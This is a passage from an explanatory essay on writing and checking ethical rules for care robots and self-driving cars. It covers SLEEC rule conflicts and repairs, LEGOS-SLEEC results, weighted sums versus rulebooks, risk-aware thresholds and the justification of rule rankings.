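Calinescu and colleagues resolve the conflict by shortening the ban to one minute. If the alarm sounds at minute 1, the robot can now call at any time from then until minute 3. Any ban shorter than two minutes would also have worked for this sequence.

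The shorter ban does not help if the events happen in the opposite order. Suppose the smoke alarm sounds at minute 0, and the user falls and refuses help at minute 1.5, before the robot has called. R2 requires a call by minute 2, but the repaired rule forbids one until minute 2.5. This is still a conflict by Getir Yaman and colleagues' definition, and it has the same form as their example of the drone with the low battery. Shortening the ban further would not remove the conflict, because the user could always fall just before R2's deadline.

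R2 could require an immediate call, since a robot that calls as soon as the smoke alarm sounds would never get into this position. Alternatively, the writers could lift the ban when the smoke alarm is already sounding. This exception would not cover an alarm that starts after the fall, because the robot checks a rule's exceptions when the trigger occurs. The writers would still need the short ban for that case.

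The second fault is that the original R3 is too restrictive. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule bars the robot from calling for help for the users who need it most. The satisfiability checker finds this fault only if someone has entered helping an unresponsive user as a purpose and specified that such a user gives no assent. The repaired rule applies the ban only if the user is responsive. To check this, the robot needs a new ability to ask "Are you okay?" and look for a response using a trained perception system.

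The repairs weaken the protection for a conscious user who refuses help, because the robot is now barred from overruling her for only one minute instead of four. After that minute, the repaired rule neither requires nor forbids a call, so the robot complies whether it phones an ambulance against her wishes after 61 seconds or never phones at all. The tools can show that a one-minute ban is compatible with a given deadline, but they cannot show whether one minute is enough respect for a refusal, which is a decision for whoever has the authority to settle the conflict.

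### What the tools found in practice

Feng and colleagues tested LEGOS-SLEEC on rules for nine systems, including the ALMI robot, a dressing robot, a self-driving car that gives way to emergency vehicles and a drone that looks for diseased trees. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the 233 rules and reviewed them by hand before using the tool. The tool took less than a minute per system on a laptop.

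It found 20 conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restrictiveness and 38 of insufficiency that the writers accepted as genuine, along with 6 false alarms. The genuine faults add up to 68, but the paper's abstract gives 62. Each conflict involved two or three rules and arose only for certain values of two or three measures, out of at least twenty, which helps to explain why careful people had overlooked them.

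More than half of the faults were gaps, and all nine sets of rules had at least one. Sixty percent of the repairs added a rule, and only 10% deleted one. These writers forgot something more often than they contradicted one another, although discussions of robot ethics focus mostly on conflicts.

All the rule writers were co-authors of the paper, although they had no part in developing the tool. They also judged whether the tool's reports were correct and whether its explanations helped. Feng and colleagues had no control group and left such a study for later, so nobody knows how many of these faults the writers would have found with a few more hours of manual review. They also did not report the rate at which the tool missed faults. The evaluation tested only the rules, so it provides no evidence that a user would be better off with a robot that followed the corrected set.

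Getir Yaman and colleagues asked five experts in law, ethics, psychology and engineering to write rules for the firefighting drone and the dressing robot, and wrote some rules themselves. Their software found 8 conflicting pairs and 22 redundant pairs among the drone's 17 rules, and 3 conflicting pairs and 6 redundant pairs among the dressing robot's 21. The experts confirmed them all. But the dressing robot's conflicts arose mainly because different experts had written the same rule using different names for the same capability. An agreed vocabulary would have prevented these conflicts with much less effort than a model checker.

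Participants in Feng and colleagues' study asked for suggestions on how to repair faults, which language models may be able to provide. Calinescu and colleagues cite 2024 work on using such models to turn norms into requirements, and a 2025 tool that uses one to help people understand and debug faulty rules. A model trained on many texts about home care might be especially good at proposing concerns that the group has forgotten. It might also propose a repair that is consistent but unwise, such as a one-second ban after a refusal. The checkers would accept either a one-second or a one-minute ban, so people still have to approve the text.

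### From rules to a working robot

Besides checking that the rules are consistent, engineers need to check that the robot follows them. They can draw its control software as a diagram of states and transitions in a language called RoboChart. Existing software translates the diagram into tock-CSP, and the model checker compares the resulting model with each rule. The model conforms to a rule if the rule permits every trace the model can produce, ignoring events that the rule does not mention.

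Calinescu and colleagues describe an example design in which the ALMI robot finishes fetching ingredients before it responds to a fall. The model checker produces a trace in which the robot calls five minutes after the user falls, although R3 allows only four. The engineers can see from the trace that they need to let the robot stop fetching ingredients sooner.

This check can also expose a clash between a norm and an engineering requirement. The dressing robot's designers had required it to complete any support call within a minute of deciding to make it. However, under one of the experts' rules, if dressing is abandoned, the robot must give the user two minutes to agree to another attempt before it calls support. The model checker found a trace in which the user falls and agrees to a call, and then dressing is abandoned. The design requires the call within a minute, while the rule forbids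 it for two. A domain expert decided that the one-minute deadline was too strict and that someone who had fallen could wait longer.

The check covers only what is in the model. After the experts had removed the faults, 2 of the 9 remaining rules for the drone and 5 of the 16 for the dressing robot concerned capabilities in the models. The models violated one of these rules for each robot. Most of the others concerned capabilities the experts had imagined for future versions.

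A simpler approach is to let the robot reason with the rules directly. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate them into propositional logic. The curtain rule becomes:

(*a* ∧ *d* → *o*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ ¬*h* → *n* ∧ *s*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ *h* → *o*)

The robot senses whether the user asks it to open the curtains (*a*), is dressed (*d*) and is highly distressed (*h*). Standard reasoning software then derives whether the robot must open them (*o*), must not open them (*n*) or must explain its refusal (*s*), and passes the result to the robot's planner. This reasoning problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large set of rules, but with a few dozen rules the delay should rarely be noticeable.

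The translation has no time limits, so it cannot represent the timing that the clash between R2 and R3 depends on. It also treats the duty to open and the duty not to open as separate statements that could both be true. An engineer has to add ¬(*o* ∧ *n*) for the software to report this as a contradiction.

The two groups also interpret a chain of exceptions differently. One drone rule requires an alarm when the camera starts, unless a person is nearby, in which case the drone flies home, unless the temperature is above 35 °C. Suppose nobody is nearby and it is 40 °C. In Getir Yaman and colleagues' language, the last exception takes priority and the drone doesn't have to do anything. In Troquard and colleagues' translation, the temperature matters only if a person is nearby, so the drone must sound its alarm. Troquard and colleagues mention that the exceptions could be bracketed differently.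 Moving the same rules from one tool to the other could therefore change what the robot does.

Calinescu and colleagues also propose that engineers use the rules to label training examples as obeying or breaking them. They further propose turning the rules into guardrails, which are separate software that monitors the robot and blocks forbidden actions. Engineers can update a guardrail when a consent procedure changes, without retraining the robot.

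The paper's description of the guardrail for falls shows how easily a rule's meaning can change at this stage. It says the guardrail blocks an emergency call unless the user assents or a higher-priority trigger applies, such as the smoke alarm. But no rule in the set gives the smoke alarm priority. Taken literally, the description also omits the condition that the user be responsive, which would bring back the problem of an unconscious user who cannot assent.

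Guardrails also depend on the robot's sensing. In the rule language, every measure has a value that the robot can read immediately, but checking whether someone on the floor is conscious takes time and can give the wrong result. Suppose the robot mistakes a voice on the television for a reply from an unconscious user. It then classes her as responsive and not assenting, so the exception replaces the duty to call. The robot waits a minute, after which the rule no longer requires it to call anyone.

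Some norms become known only once the robot is in someone's home. Calinescu and colleagues cite 2025 work on robots that adapt their tasks to such norms as they arise, and they consider keeping the formal guarantees when the rules change to be an open problem. Repeating the consistency check is probably the easy part, since LEGOS-SLEEC takes less than a minute, while asking the people affected whether the new rule is acceptable takes much longer.

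### Whether a list of exceptions can be complete

The main objection to this approach is that nobody can foresee every exception. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. R3's writers, for example, added an exception for refusal and then a condition for unconsciousness, but a user who has hit her head may be awake and refuse help because she is confused. Under the revised rule, the robot would treat her like anyone else who refuses. An exception for confusion would require a way to detect it, which is particularly difficult when the robot's users already have mild cognitive impairments.

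Townsend and colleagues concede that the specification of principles is incomplete by nature. They argue that a principle covering every possible circumstance would be too long to use or learn, but that a finite set of rules can always be extended. This is a fair defence of writing rules at all, since statutes and safety standards are also incomplete and still prevent a great deal of harm.

Relying on the rules is harder to defend for a robot than for a human carer, who can use her judgement when her instructions don't cover a case or would be absurd to follow. When no rule applies, a robot does whatever the rest of its software produces. A rule that applies by mistake can be worse, because the robot does harm by obeying it. For example, a robot following the original R3 would have left an unconscious woman on the floor.

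The checkers help only with problems that people have described. LEGOS-SLEEC can show that the rules prevent every listed concern and allow every listed purpose, but people write both lists. Townsend and colleagues' process stops when nobody raises a further concern, which depends partly on who takes part and how tired they are. In Feng and colleagues' evaluation, all nine rule sets still had gaps after their writers had reviewed them manually. Calinescu and colleagues accept that developers need, but do not yet have, formal criteria for when to stop.

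One possible criterion is the number of genuine new concerns that carers and users raise in each session when shown finished rules they had no part in writing. A company could deploy the robot once this number stayed below an agreed limit, and keep counting afterwards. This would measure how incomplete the rules are. The robot would still need an order of priority among its rules, such as a rulebook provides, for conflicts that nobody listed.

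## Weighing and ranking requirements that cannot all be met

Even the repaired rules for the ALMI robot can conflict. If the user falls and refuses help shortly before the smoke alarm's deadline, the robot may have to call emergency support by minute 2 but not before minute 2.5, so it must break one of the rules. Its software can still distinguish a slight violation from a serious one if someone has defined how to measure the difference.

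Engineers call such a measure a violation score. It is zero when the robot complies fully and rises as the robot's behaviour gets worse. Here, both scores could be in minutes. If the robot calls at minute 2, it meets the alarm's deadline but calls half a minute too soon after the refusal, so its scores are 0 and 0.5. If it calls at minute 2.5, the scores are 0.5 and 0. At minute 2.25, both scores are 0.25. To choose a time, the robot needs a rule for combining the two scores.

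### Adding up the violations

The most familiar rule is the weighted sum. The designer multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, and the robot takes the action with the lowest total. With equal weights, every call between minute 2 and minute 2.5 has the same total. With unequal weights, the lowest total is at minute 2 if the deadline weighs more and at minute 2.5 if the refusal does. A tiny change in the weights can therefore shift the call by half a minute.

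A weighted sum can also exclude a reasonable compromise altogether. Suppose there is no fire and the robot can respond to a fall in three ways. Its designers have scored each for harm and for loss of privacy.

| Response | Harm | Privacy loss | Sum | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream video of the user to an emergency operator | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tell nobody | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
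| Send her daughter a text message without pictures | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

All three responses are Pareto-optimal, which means that no other response does better on one requirement without doing worse on the other. But the text message never has the lowest weighted sum. If harm has a weight of *w* and privacy a weight of 1 − *w*, the totals are 10(1 − *w*) for the video, 10*w* for silence, and 6 for the message. The first two totals add up to 10, so at least one of them is always 5 or less.

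The sum would find the message if its scores were (4, 4), because that point lies below the straight line from (0, 10) to (10, 0), but (6, 6) lies above the line. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) write in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that weighted sums cannot capture the non-convex regions of the Pareto front, the set of all Pareto-optimal options.

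The sum can be defended if only long-run averages matter, because a coin toss between video and silence has average scores of (5, 5), which beats the message on both counts. But a user who falls once gets either full exposure or no help from the toss, so she may reasonably prefer the message.

A robot that minimises the weighted maximum, which is the larger of the two weighted scores, chooses the message whenever *w* is between 0.375 and 0.625. However, with equal weights this method ranks (6, 6) and (6, 0) as equally good, although the second is better, so a designer who uses it needs a tie-breaker.

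Both methods also depend on weights that are hard to set. Halder and colleagues warn that suitable weights vary greatly between scenarios and that people easily misinterpret them. A weight's effect also depends on the unit of measurement. If an engineer switches from counting minutes of video to counting images, at 30 images per second, the same weight makes privacy count 1,800 times as much.

### Limits that must not be crossed

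A designer can avoid weighing harm against privacy loss by making harm a hard constraint. The robot then minimises privacy loss among the responses whose harm is no more than 6, so it sends the message. This suits requirements that nobody at the company may trade away, such as a statute or a certified stopping distance. The result can still depend heavily on the exact limit. If the designer lowers it from 6 to 5, the robot streams video instead.

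Constraints can't select an action when none meets all of them. If the limits are 5 for harm and 5 for privacy loss, none of the three responses qualifies. When the software finds no permitted action, the robot usually uses a fallback such as stopping. For a home-care robot whose user is on the floor, stopping means telling nobody, which has the worst harm score of the three. Self-driving cars face the same problem. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a highway where the speed limit is 65 miles per hour but most people drive at 80. Obeying the limit and keeping up with traffic could each increase the risk of an accident.

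In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) argue that a machine in the physical world has to choose the least catastrophic outcome even if every possible outcome is catastrophic. They therefore do not treat any problem as infeasible.

Halder and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their car first looks for a path that meets every requirement and may then try to repair a path that doesn't. It searches for the path with the least serious violations only if this fails. Because the car would then be breaking rules deliberately, they want a safety operator or an automated verification system to approve the path. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. A person would have time to approve a slow detour around a broken-down lorry but not a swerve in the last second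 before a crash, so the check would have to be automatic in the most urgent cases.

### What a single reward cannot express

Many robots learn their behaviour by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each step, and learns to earn the highest total. Designers who want such a robot to respect several requirements often subtract a penalty for each violation from the reward, which is another weighted sum and has the same weakness.

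Vamplew and colleagues observed in *Human-Aligned Artificial Intelligence Is a Multiobjective Problem* (2018) that ethical, legal and safety frameworks all require a decision-maker to consider several factors that may conflict. They argued against reducing these factors to a single total. They proposed that an AI system keep a separate value for each factor and combine the values only when it selects an action, using a rule that need not be a sum.

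In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2023), Skalse and Abate examined mathematically when a single Markovian reward can replace several. A Markovian reward depends only on the current step, not on what happened earlier. They considered tasks that judge a robot's overall behaviour by its average totals on several such rewards. Apart from trivial cases, one reward can produce the same judgements only if the task already uses a weighted sum of those totals. One reward therefore can't express a strict ranking of the requirements, or the goal of doing as well as possible on whichever requirement fares worst.

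The result still allows a designer to have the robot keep running totals of harm and privacy loss, treat them as part of the current situation, and receive a single penalty at the end equal to the larger total. The robot would then send the text message, because the message earns a penalty of only 6, while a coin toss between video and silence earns 10 whichever way it lands. The designer cannot use this method to judge the averages themselves, for example by requiring that average harm across all users take strict priority over average privacy loss.

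### Rulebooks

Censi and colleagues developed rulebooks at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, to put safety, law, ethics and local driving customs into one specification. A rulebook consists of rules, each with its own violation score, and an order of priority among them.

A rule is a function *r* that assigns a number of zero or more to each possible outcome *x*. An outcome is a complete course of events, including the movements of everyone else on the road. Almost any score is allowed, but Censi and colleagues advise choosing one that still gives useful guidance when the car has to break the rule. If a speed-limit rule scores 1 for any speeding, a car that is already speeding can't improve its score by slowing down. They suggest counting the time above the limit, perhaps multiplied by the largest excess. With a limit of 45 km/h, counting only time gives ten seconds at 46 km/h a worse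 score than eight seconds at 90 km/h, 10 against 8. Multiplying by the excess changes the scores to 10 and 360.

For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting someone at least brakes as hard as it can. This improves on a plain ban, but the formula contains an ethical judgement that they probably did not intend. A heavy car that hits a pedestrian accelerates her to roughly its own speed *v*, transferring about ½*mv*² of energy, where *m* is her mass. A 20-kilogram child therefore receives a quarter as much energy as an 80-kilogram adult, so the score, taken literally, makes hitting the child the better option. Someone has to review the scores as carefully as the priorities.

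The priority order may put one rule above another, give two rules equal rank, or leave them unranked relative to each other. Wongpiromsarn, a co-author of the original rulebooks paper, gives an example of each. Avoiding a collision ranks above using the turn signals correctly. Staying on the drivable surface and respecting lane direction have equal rank. The safety of property and that of animals are unranked relative to each other.

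Comparing two outcomes then works as follows. An outcome *x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every rule *r* that *x* breaks more seriously than *y* does, there is some higher-ranked rule that *x* breaks less seriously. In symbols:

*x* ≲ *y* if, for every *r* with *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), there is an *r*′ ranked above *r* with *r*′(*x*) < *r*′(*y*)

Censi and colleagues prove that, under this relation, if *x* is at least as good as *y* and *y* is at least as good as *z*, then *x* is at least as good as *z*. A car that follows a rulebook therefore cannot prefer braking to swerving, swerving to continuing, and continuing to braking. If every rule ranks above or below every other, the relation becomes a lexicographic order, in which a lower rule counts only between outcomes that tie on all higher ones.

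In their simplest driving example, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle and can avoid it only by crossing a double solid line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses. A SLEEC rule would need an explicit exception for this case. With a rulebook, the car could also drive into a closed cycle lane or onto a kerb to avoid a collision, without an added exception, if the rules against driving there also rank below the collision rule.

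### Fault against severity

Now suppose another car is coming the other way, so crossing the line would also cause a collision. Censi and colleagues split the collision rule in two and rank avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault above avoiding those that others cause, so the car stays in its lane.

They tested this choice with a planner whose input showed two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both approaching at 1 metre per second. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it could not stop in time. With a single collision rule that scored the speed at impact, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, because the longer path left more distance for braking. With fault ranked first, the planner kept the car in its lane, where it hit the vehicle driving against the traffic.

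The second choice therefore accepts a faster impact in exchange for a better legal position. On these figures, a car that brakes at once and stays in its lane is still moving at about 4 metres per second when it hits. One can defend the ranking as fair, since a driver who is keeping to her own lane has a strong claim not to be hit for someone else's benefit. An injured passenger might disagree. Under the rulebook, the company must write down whether the legal or the safety requirement comes first, but the rulebook does not resolve the disagreement between them.

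### Leaving some priorities open

In another example from Censi and colleagues, the rulebook leaves rules unranked. A car meets an obstacle and has four possible paths.

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Leaves its lane | Passes too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| *b* | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| *c* | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| *d* | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

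The rule against being blocked has the highest priority, and the rule for a short path has the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance lie between them, but neither ranks above the other.

The order ranks four of the six pairs of paths. Path *a* is worse than the other three because only *a* breaks the highest rule. Path *c* is better than *d* because it is shorter and otherwise equal. Paths *b* and *c* are unranked because *b* is worse on clearance, *c* is worse on lane keeping, and no higher rule distinguishes them. Paths *b* and *d* are unranked for the same reason, even though *d* is also longer than *b*.

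If someone ranks lane keeping above clearance, the order from best to worst is *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*, and the car squeezes past the obstacle within its lane. If they rank clearance above lane keeping, the order is *c*, *d*, *b*, *a*, and the car moves out. Either way, *c* is better than *d*, and *a* is the worst.

Censi and colleagues generalise this into three operations that make a rulebook more specific.

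| Operation | What the designer does |
|---|---|
| Priority refinement | Adds a priority between rules that had none |
| Rule aggregation | Merges two rules of equal rank into one, using a function that increases strictly with both scores, such as a weighted sum |
| Rule augmentation | Adds a new rule below all the existing ones |

They prove that all three operations preserve every strict preference, so an outcome that was better than another before the operation is still better afterwards. The operations can only break ties or settle unranked pairs. A regulator could therefore publish a short rulebook and let each manufacturer extend it with these operations, without any extension reversing a preference the regulator has fixed.

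The guarantee does not cover a new rule placed in the middle or at the top, because such a rule can override those below it. This limits one use that Censi and colleagues propose, in which each country adds local rules, such as the side of the road to drive on, to an international rulebook. If that rulebook already ends with passenger comfort, augmentation would rank the side of the road below comfort, which would be absurd. The international rulebook must either leave out minor rules such as comfort or include a high-ranking rule to drive on the side that local law prescribes. Security requirements raise a similar problem because companies often discover them after an attack. A new rule against accepting unsigned commands would belong near the top, so the company would have to recheck which of its robot's earlier preferences still hold.

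Aggregating rules reintroduces weights. In another of Censi and colleagues' experiments, a stationary vehicle kept the car from changing lanes at the proper distance before a junction. The planner summed two penalties, one for changing lanes too close to the junction and one for turning sharply, and the best path depended on the weight given to sharp turning. A rulebook confines weighing to rules of similar importance, so a mistaken weight on comfort cannot cause a collision.

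Censi and colleagues propose that a car learn minor quantities, such as how much clearance local drivers leave. They say that even adversarial data could not compromise safety, because the safety rules rank higher. This is plausible if an attacker only feeds the car misleading examples of driving style. It would not hold if the attacker made the camera miss a pedestrian, because the car would then calculate a collision score of zero.

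nuTonomy's own software used about 15 rules. The company estimated that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including one against scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen priority groups. Censi and colleagues regard only human safety's place at the top as settled. They think that the other important priorities should come from public debate and regulation and not from engineers, a hope that Arrow's theorem on combining people's rankings complicates.

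### When large weights can imitate a ranking

An engineer might wonder whether a ranking is just a weighted sum with very large weights at the top. Sometimes it is. Take a higher rule *r*₁ and a lower rule *r*₂, and let the total be *Wr*₁ + *r*₂. If two options differ on the higher rule by at least δ, the better one saves at least *W*δ. On the lower rule, it can lose at most the whole range *R* of that rule's scores. The total therefore always agrees with the ranking if

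*W* > *R*/δ

For example, if a robot measures impact speed in whole metres per second and delay in seconds from 0 to 600, any weight on speed above 600 makes speed always outrank delay. If it measures speed to a thousandth of a metre per second, the weight must be above 600,000. With more than two rules, each weight must be large enough that the smallest measurable change under its rule outweighs the largest combined effect of all the rules below it.

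If the higher score can take any value on a continuous scale, δ can be arbitrarily small, so no weight is large enough. More complicated formulas don't help either, because each of the uncountably many values of the higher score would need its own separate stretch of totals to make room for the lower score, and a number line has room for only countably many such stretches. This also helps to explain Skalse and Abate's result, because a robot that may choose at random between two behaviours can vary its average harm by arbitrarily small amounts.

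Halder and colleagues can combine scores into a single total because they sort each score into a limited number of intervals. In their example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. Collision is scored 0 or 1, lack of progress 0 to 6, and leaving the lane 0 to 3. They write these scores side by side in binary, which gives them weights of 32, 4 and 1. A path with a collision, a progress score of 4 and no lane violation totals 32 + 16 + 0 = 48. The best path, with scores of 0, 1 and 1, totals 5. A collision always outweighs the other two rules, which together can add at most 27.

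The weights grow quickly. Halder and colleagues' larger experiments use twelve rules, ten of which have 32 possible values each, and the top weight is 2⁵¹, or about two quadrillion. A computer can handle such numbers easily, but nobody would arrive at them by tuning weights by hand.

### Whether a strict ranking would stop the robot from moving

A serious objection to strict rankings is that they give lower-ranked requirements almost no influence. Halder and colleagues illustrate this with two options that score (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2), where lower scores are better. The first option wins because it is 0.001 better on the higher-ranked rule, even though it is fifty times worse on the lower-ranked one.

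A home-care robot might bump into its user whenever it moves, but not while it is parked. If the highest-ranked rule is to minimise the average harm from the robot's own operation, the robot will never leave its charging station, however good its brakes are. The designers could also count the harm of not bringing the user's medicine under that rule, but they would then be weighing the two kinds of harm against each other within that rule, which the ranking was supposed to avoid.

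Ignoring small differences in harm can make the robot's preferences circular if it compares options in pairs. Suppose that options A, B and C have harm scores of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, that differences below 1 count as ties, and that the lower-ranked rule favours C over B and B over A. B beats A and C beats B, because each pair ties on harm, but A beats C because their scores differ by 1.2, so no option is best.

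Halder and colleagues' fixed intervals avoid such cycles. Exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 km/h and by 1 km/h can fall in the same interval, while 10 km/h falls in a worse one. But two nearly equal scores still count as different if a boundary separates them, so the oversensitivity remains there. Coarse intervals also discard information. In their main experiments, the collision rule distinguishes only between a collision and no collision, so a crash at 5 km/h ties with one at 50 km/h and lower-ranked rules decide between them. Halder and colleagues note that other divisions are possible, and a finer one would be wise for collisions.

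Even with the intervals, staying parked at the charging station ranks above any movement with a harm score above zero, however small, because a score of exactly zero has its own interval. The robot needs a threshold below which risk counts as zero.

### Risk-aware rulebooks

Wongpiromsarn's risk-aware rulebooks provide such thresholds. The original rulebooks judge an outcome once everyone has moved, but a robot has to choose before it knows what other people will do. Each of its possible paths therefore has a range of violation scores with different probabilities. For each rule, the designer chooses a risk measure ρ, which summarises that range as one number, and an acceptable level γ. The rule's new score is the excess:

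*r*_risk = max(ρ − γ, 0)

Common risk measures include the average and the worst case. Value at risk is the level that the score does not exceed in a stated share of cases, such as 99%. It does not measure how bad the remaining 1% are. Conditional value at risk is roughly the average score over those worst cases.

In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is driving at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a group of people on the pavement 25 metres ahead. One of them might step into the road, and some are more likely to do so if the car slows down, because they think it is letting them cross. The collision score is the square of the speed at impact.

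| What the car does | Chance that someone steps out | Collision score if so | Lane keeping | Traffic flow | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slows gently | 1% | 175 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Brakes to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Keeps its speed but moves over by 1 metre | 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Collision avoidance ranks first and lane keeping second. Traffic flow and comfort come below them, unranked against each other.

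Slowing gently makes a collision ten times as likely as keeping the same speed, although it looks cautious. Its average collision score is worse, at 1.75 instead of 0.225, but its worst case is better, at 175 instead of 225. The measures can also give different results for a single action. At the 99% level, the value at risk of slowing gently is 0, since a collision happens in only 1% of cases, while the conditional value at risk is 175.

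With thresholds, each of the four actions can rank highest. Otherwise the car would brake to a stop for every group of people on the pavement, which is the paralysis that critics of strict rankings predict.

| What the designer accepts | Best action |
|---|---|
| A collision chance of up to 0.1%, but no lane departure | Keep the same speed |
| No chance of a collision, but a lane departure of up to 1 metre | Move over |
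| No chance of a collision and no lane departure | Brake to a stop |
| A worst-case collision score of up to 200, but no lane departure | Slow gently |

The priority order is the same in all four rows. Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator could write an ordinary rulebook for judging outcomes afterwards and that designers could add the risk measures and thresholds. But a regulator who lets the manufacturer choose those measures and thresholds also lets it decide whether the car brakes for pedestrians.

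Thresholds for a single manoeuvre can also be misleading, because small risks add up when the manoeuvre is repeated. A car that passed twenty such groups a day, with a 0.1% chance of collision each time, would hit someone every fifty days on average. The probabilities in the example are illustrative, and a real threshold would have to account for how often the situation arises.

Another drawback is that a robot gains nothing by reducing a risk that is already below the threshold. Wongpiromsarn proves that if any path stays within all the thresholds, then every such path is optimal, including one that passes a person more closely than it needs to. The designer can easily fix this through rule augmentation, by adding the collision rule a second time, without a threshold, below all the others. The robot would then reduce risk whenever it could do so without doing worse on any other rule, and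 it would still leave its charging station.

Each rule can have its own risk measure, which is useful when a specification covers both safety and security. Engineers can estimate how often faults and careless pedestrians occur, so an average or a conditional value at risk makes sense for them. An attacker looks for the situation in which the robot does the most harm, so the worst case is usually the better choice for a security rule.

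### Planners that follow ranked rules

A ranking is useful only if a robot can apply it quickly enough. The traditional method optimises each rule in turn, from the highest down, and fixes each result as a constraint on the rules below. Halder and colleagues compared it with their own method, which uses a single total, on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. They used twelve ranked rules, ranging from the car's physical limits and collision avoidance down to keeping to a schedule. The traditional method took 4.9 seconds on average and found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios, because it had to discard every path that fell short of an earlier result. Their method took 0.38 seconds, and the solutions were nearly identical where both methods succeeded.

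This is a large improvement, but 0.38 seconds on a workstation is still almost twice the 0.2 seconds between the planner's time steps. The planner also assumes that other vehicles keep a constant velocity. In one scenario, the car moved aside for an ambulance, returned to its lane, and then had to brake hard when another driver pulled out in front of it.

The same scenario shows how much depends on the violation scores, even when the ranking stays the same. When Halder and colleagues scored violations only by how long they lasted, the car drove off the road to make way for the ambulance and never returned. When they scored only the largest deviation, the planner could not distinguish well between returning to the lane and staying outside it. The car returned quickly when they used their own score, which combines size and duration using a weight.

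*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) presents a planner for risk-aware rulebooks. The planner divides the possible paths into regions and discards any region that cannot contain the best path under the rules considered so far. If time runs out, it returns the best path found, with a limit on how far that path could be from the best on each rule. The limit is valid only if the planner has correct information about how sharply the risks can change between neighbouring paths.

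In a simulated test, a car had to merge between two others on a highway. The rules, in order of priority, covered collisions, hard braking by the car behind, a three-second gap to both cars, and comfort. The planner started from a path that exceeded the braking threshold by 0.28 m/s² and the comfort threshold by 0.6. Within 22 milliseconds, it found a path that met the first three thresholds and exceeded the last by 0.40. This time excludes evaluating the risks, for which the software simulated 200 combinations of driver behaviour for every path it considered. Wongpiromsarn expects a neural network to replace these simulations in practice, but acknowledges that the guarantees do not yet allow for such a network's errors. The test also relied on sampled estimates of how sharply the risks change.

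The planner allowed the gap to fall short of the three-second rule by up to 2 seconds, averaged over the worst tenth of cases. Some tolerance was necessary because the two other cars started only about 5.3 seconds apart, so the merging car could not have kept three seconds from both unless they made room. But with this much tolerance, the planner counts the rule as satisfied even if the gap shrinks to an average of one second in those cases.

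## Whether one ranking can be justified

A planner can follow a ranked list of rules whether or not anyone had good reasons for ranking them that way. A company that wants to defend its home-care robot's ranking to users, regulators and courts needs an argument with roughly four premises:

1. Every requirement has an equivalent test on the robot's observable behaviour.
2. Where two requirements collide, people can compare what is at stake under each.
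3. A sound procedure exists for turning the rankings given by several requirements, or by several people, into one.
4. The resulting ranking holds in every context where the robot works.

If all four were true, one specification could give the robot the right answer in any conflict, and anyone who disagreed with it would be mistaken. None is always true, but each holds for many requirements.

### Turning requirements into tests

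Censi and colleagues restrict rulebooks to what an outside observer can measure, which includes actions and outcomes but not the car's internal states. This works well for stopping distances and unauthorised network connections, but less well for legal duties that contain words such as "reasonable".

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general terms have a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers a car, but may not cover a toy car or, today, a delivery robot. Hart thought better drafting could never remove all such doubt, because lawmakers don't know which cases will arise and haven't decided what they would want in cases they never imagined.

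Suppose the law requires a care robot to take reasonable steps to confirm that a fallen user is refusing help. An engineer might turn this into a test in which the robot must ask twice, thirty seconds apart. The engineer is then predicting what a court would accept. If a court later decides that the robot should have asked again because the user sounded confused, the robot will have broken the law even though it passed the test. Legislators can make this mismatch less likely by putting numbers in the law, as they do with speed limits. But traffic codes usually keep a general duty to drive more slowly in bad conditions, because fixed limits can't cover every situation.

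A rule that sounds measurable can have several equally plausible tests. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, formalised 19 driving rules and compared the results with people's preferences between pairs of possible paths. One rule was to stay on the correct side of the road. Checking only the centre of the car instead of its whole outline changed how the rules ranked the two paths in 69 pairs, and changed which rule decided the result in 171. Agreement with the human preferences fell only from 81.0% to 79.0%, so the human data gave little reason to choose one test over the other.

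Some duties concern the reason for an action. Suppose a driverless taxi passes one waiting person and picks up another. This may be fine if the second person was nearer, but it is illegal discrimination if the software responded to the first person's skin colour. Both cases can look identical from outside, so a violation score for a single outcome can't distinguish them. Engineers can rerun the situation a thousand times in simulation, changing only the person's skin colour, to see whether the taxi's choice changes, which no court can do with a human driver. This test still relies on observable behaviour, but it looks for a pattern across many runs, so the specification has to include it alongside the rulebook.

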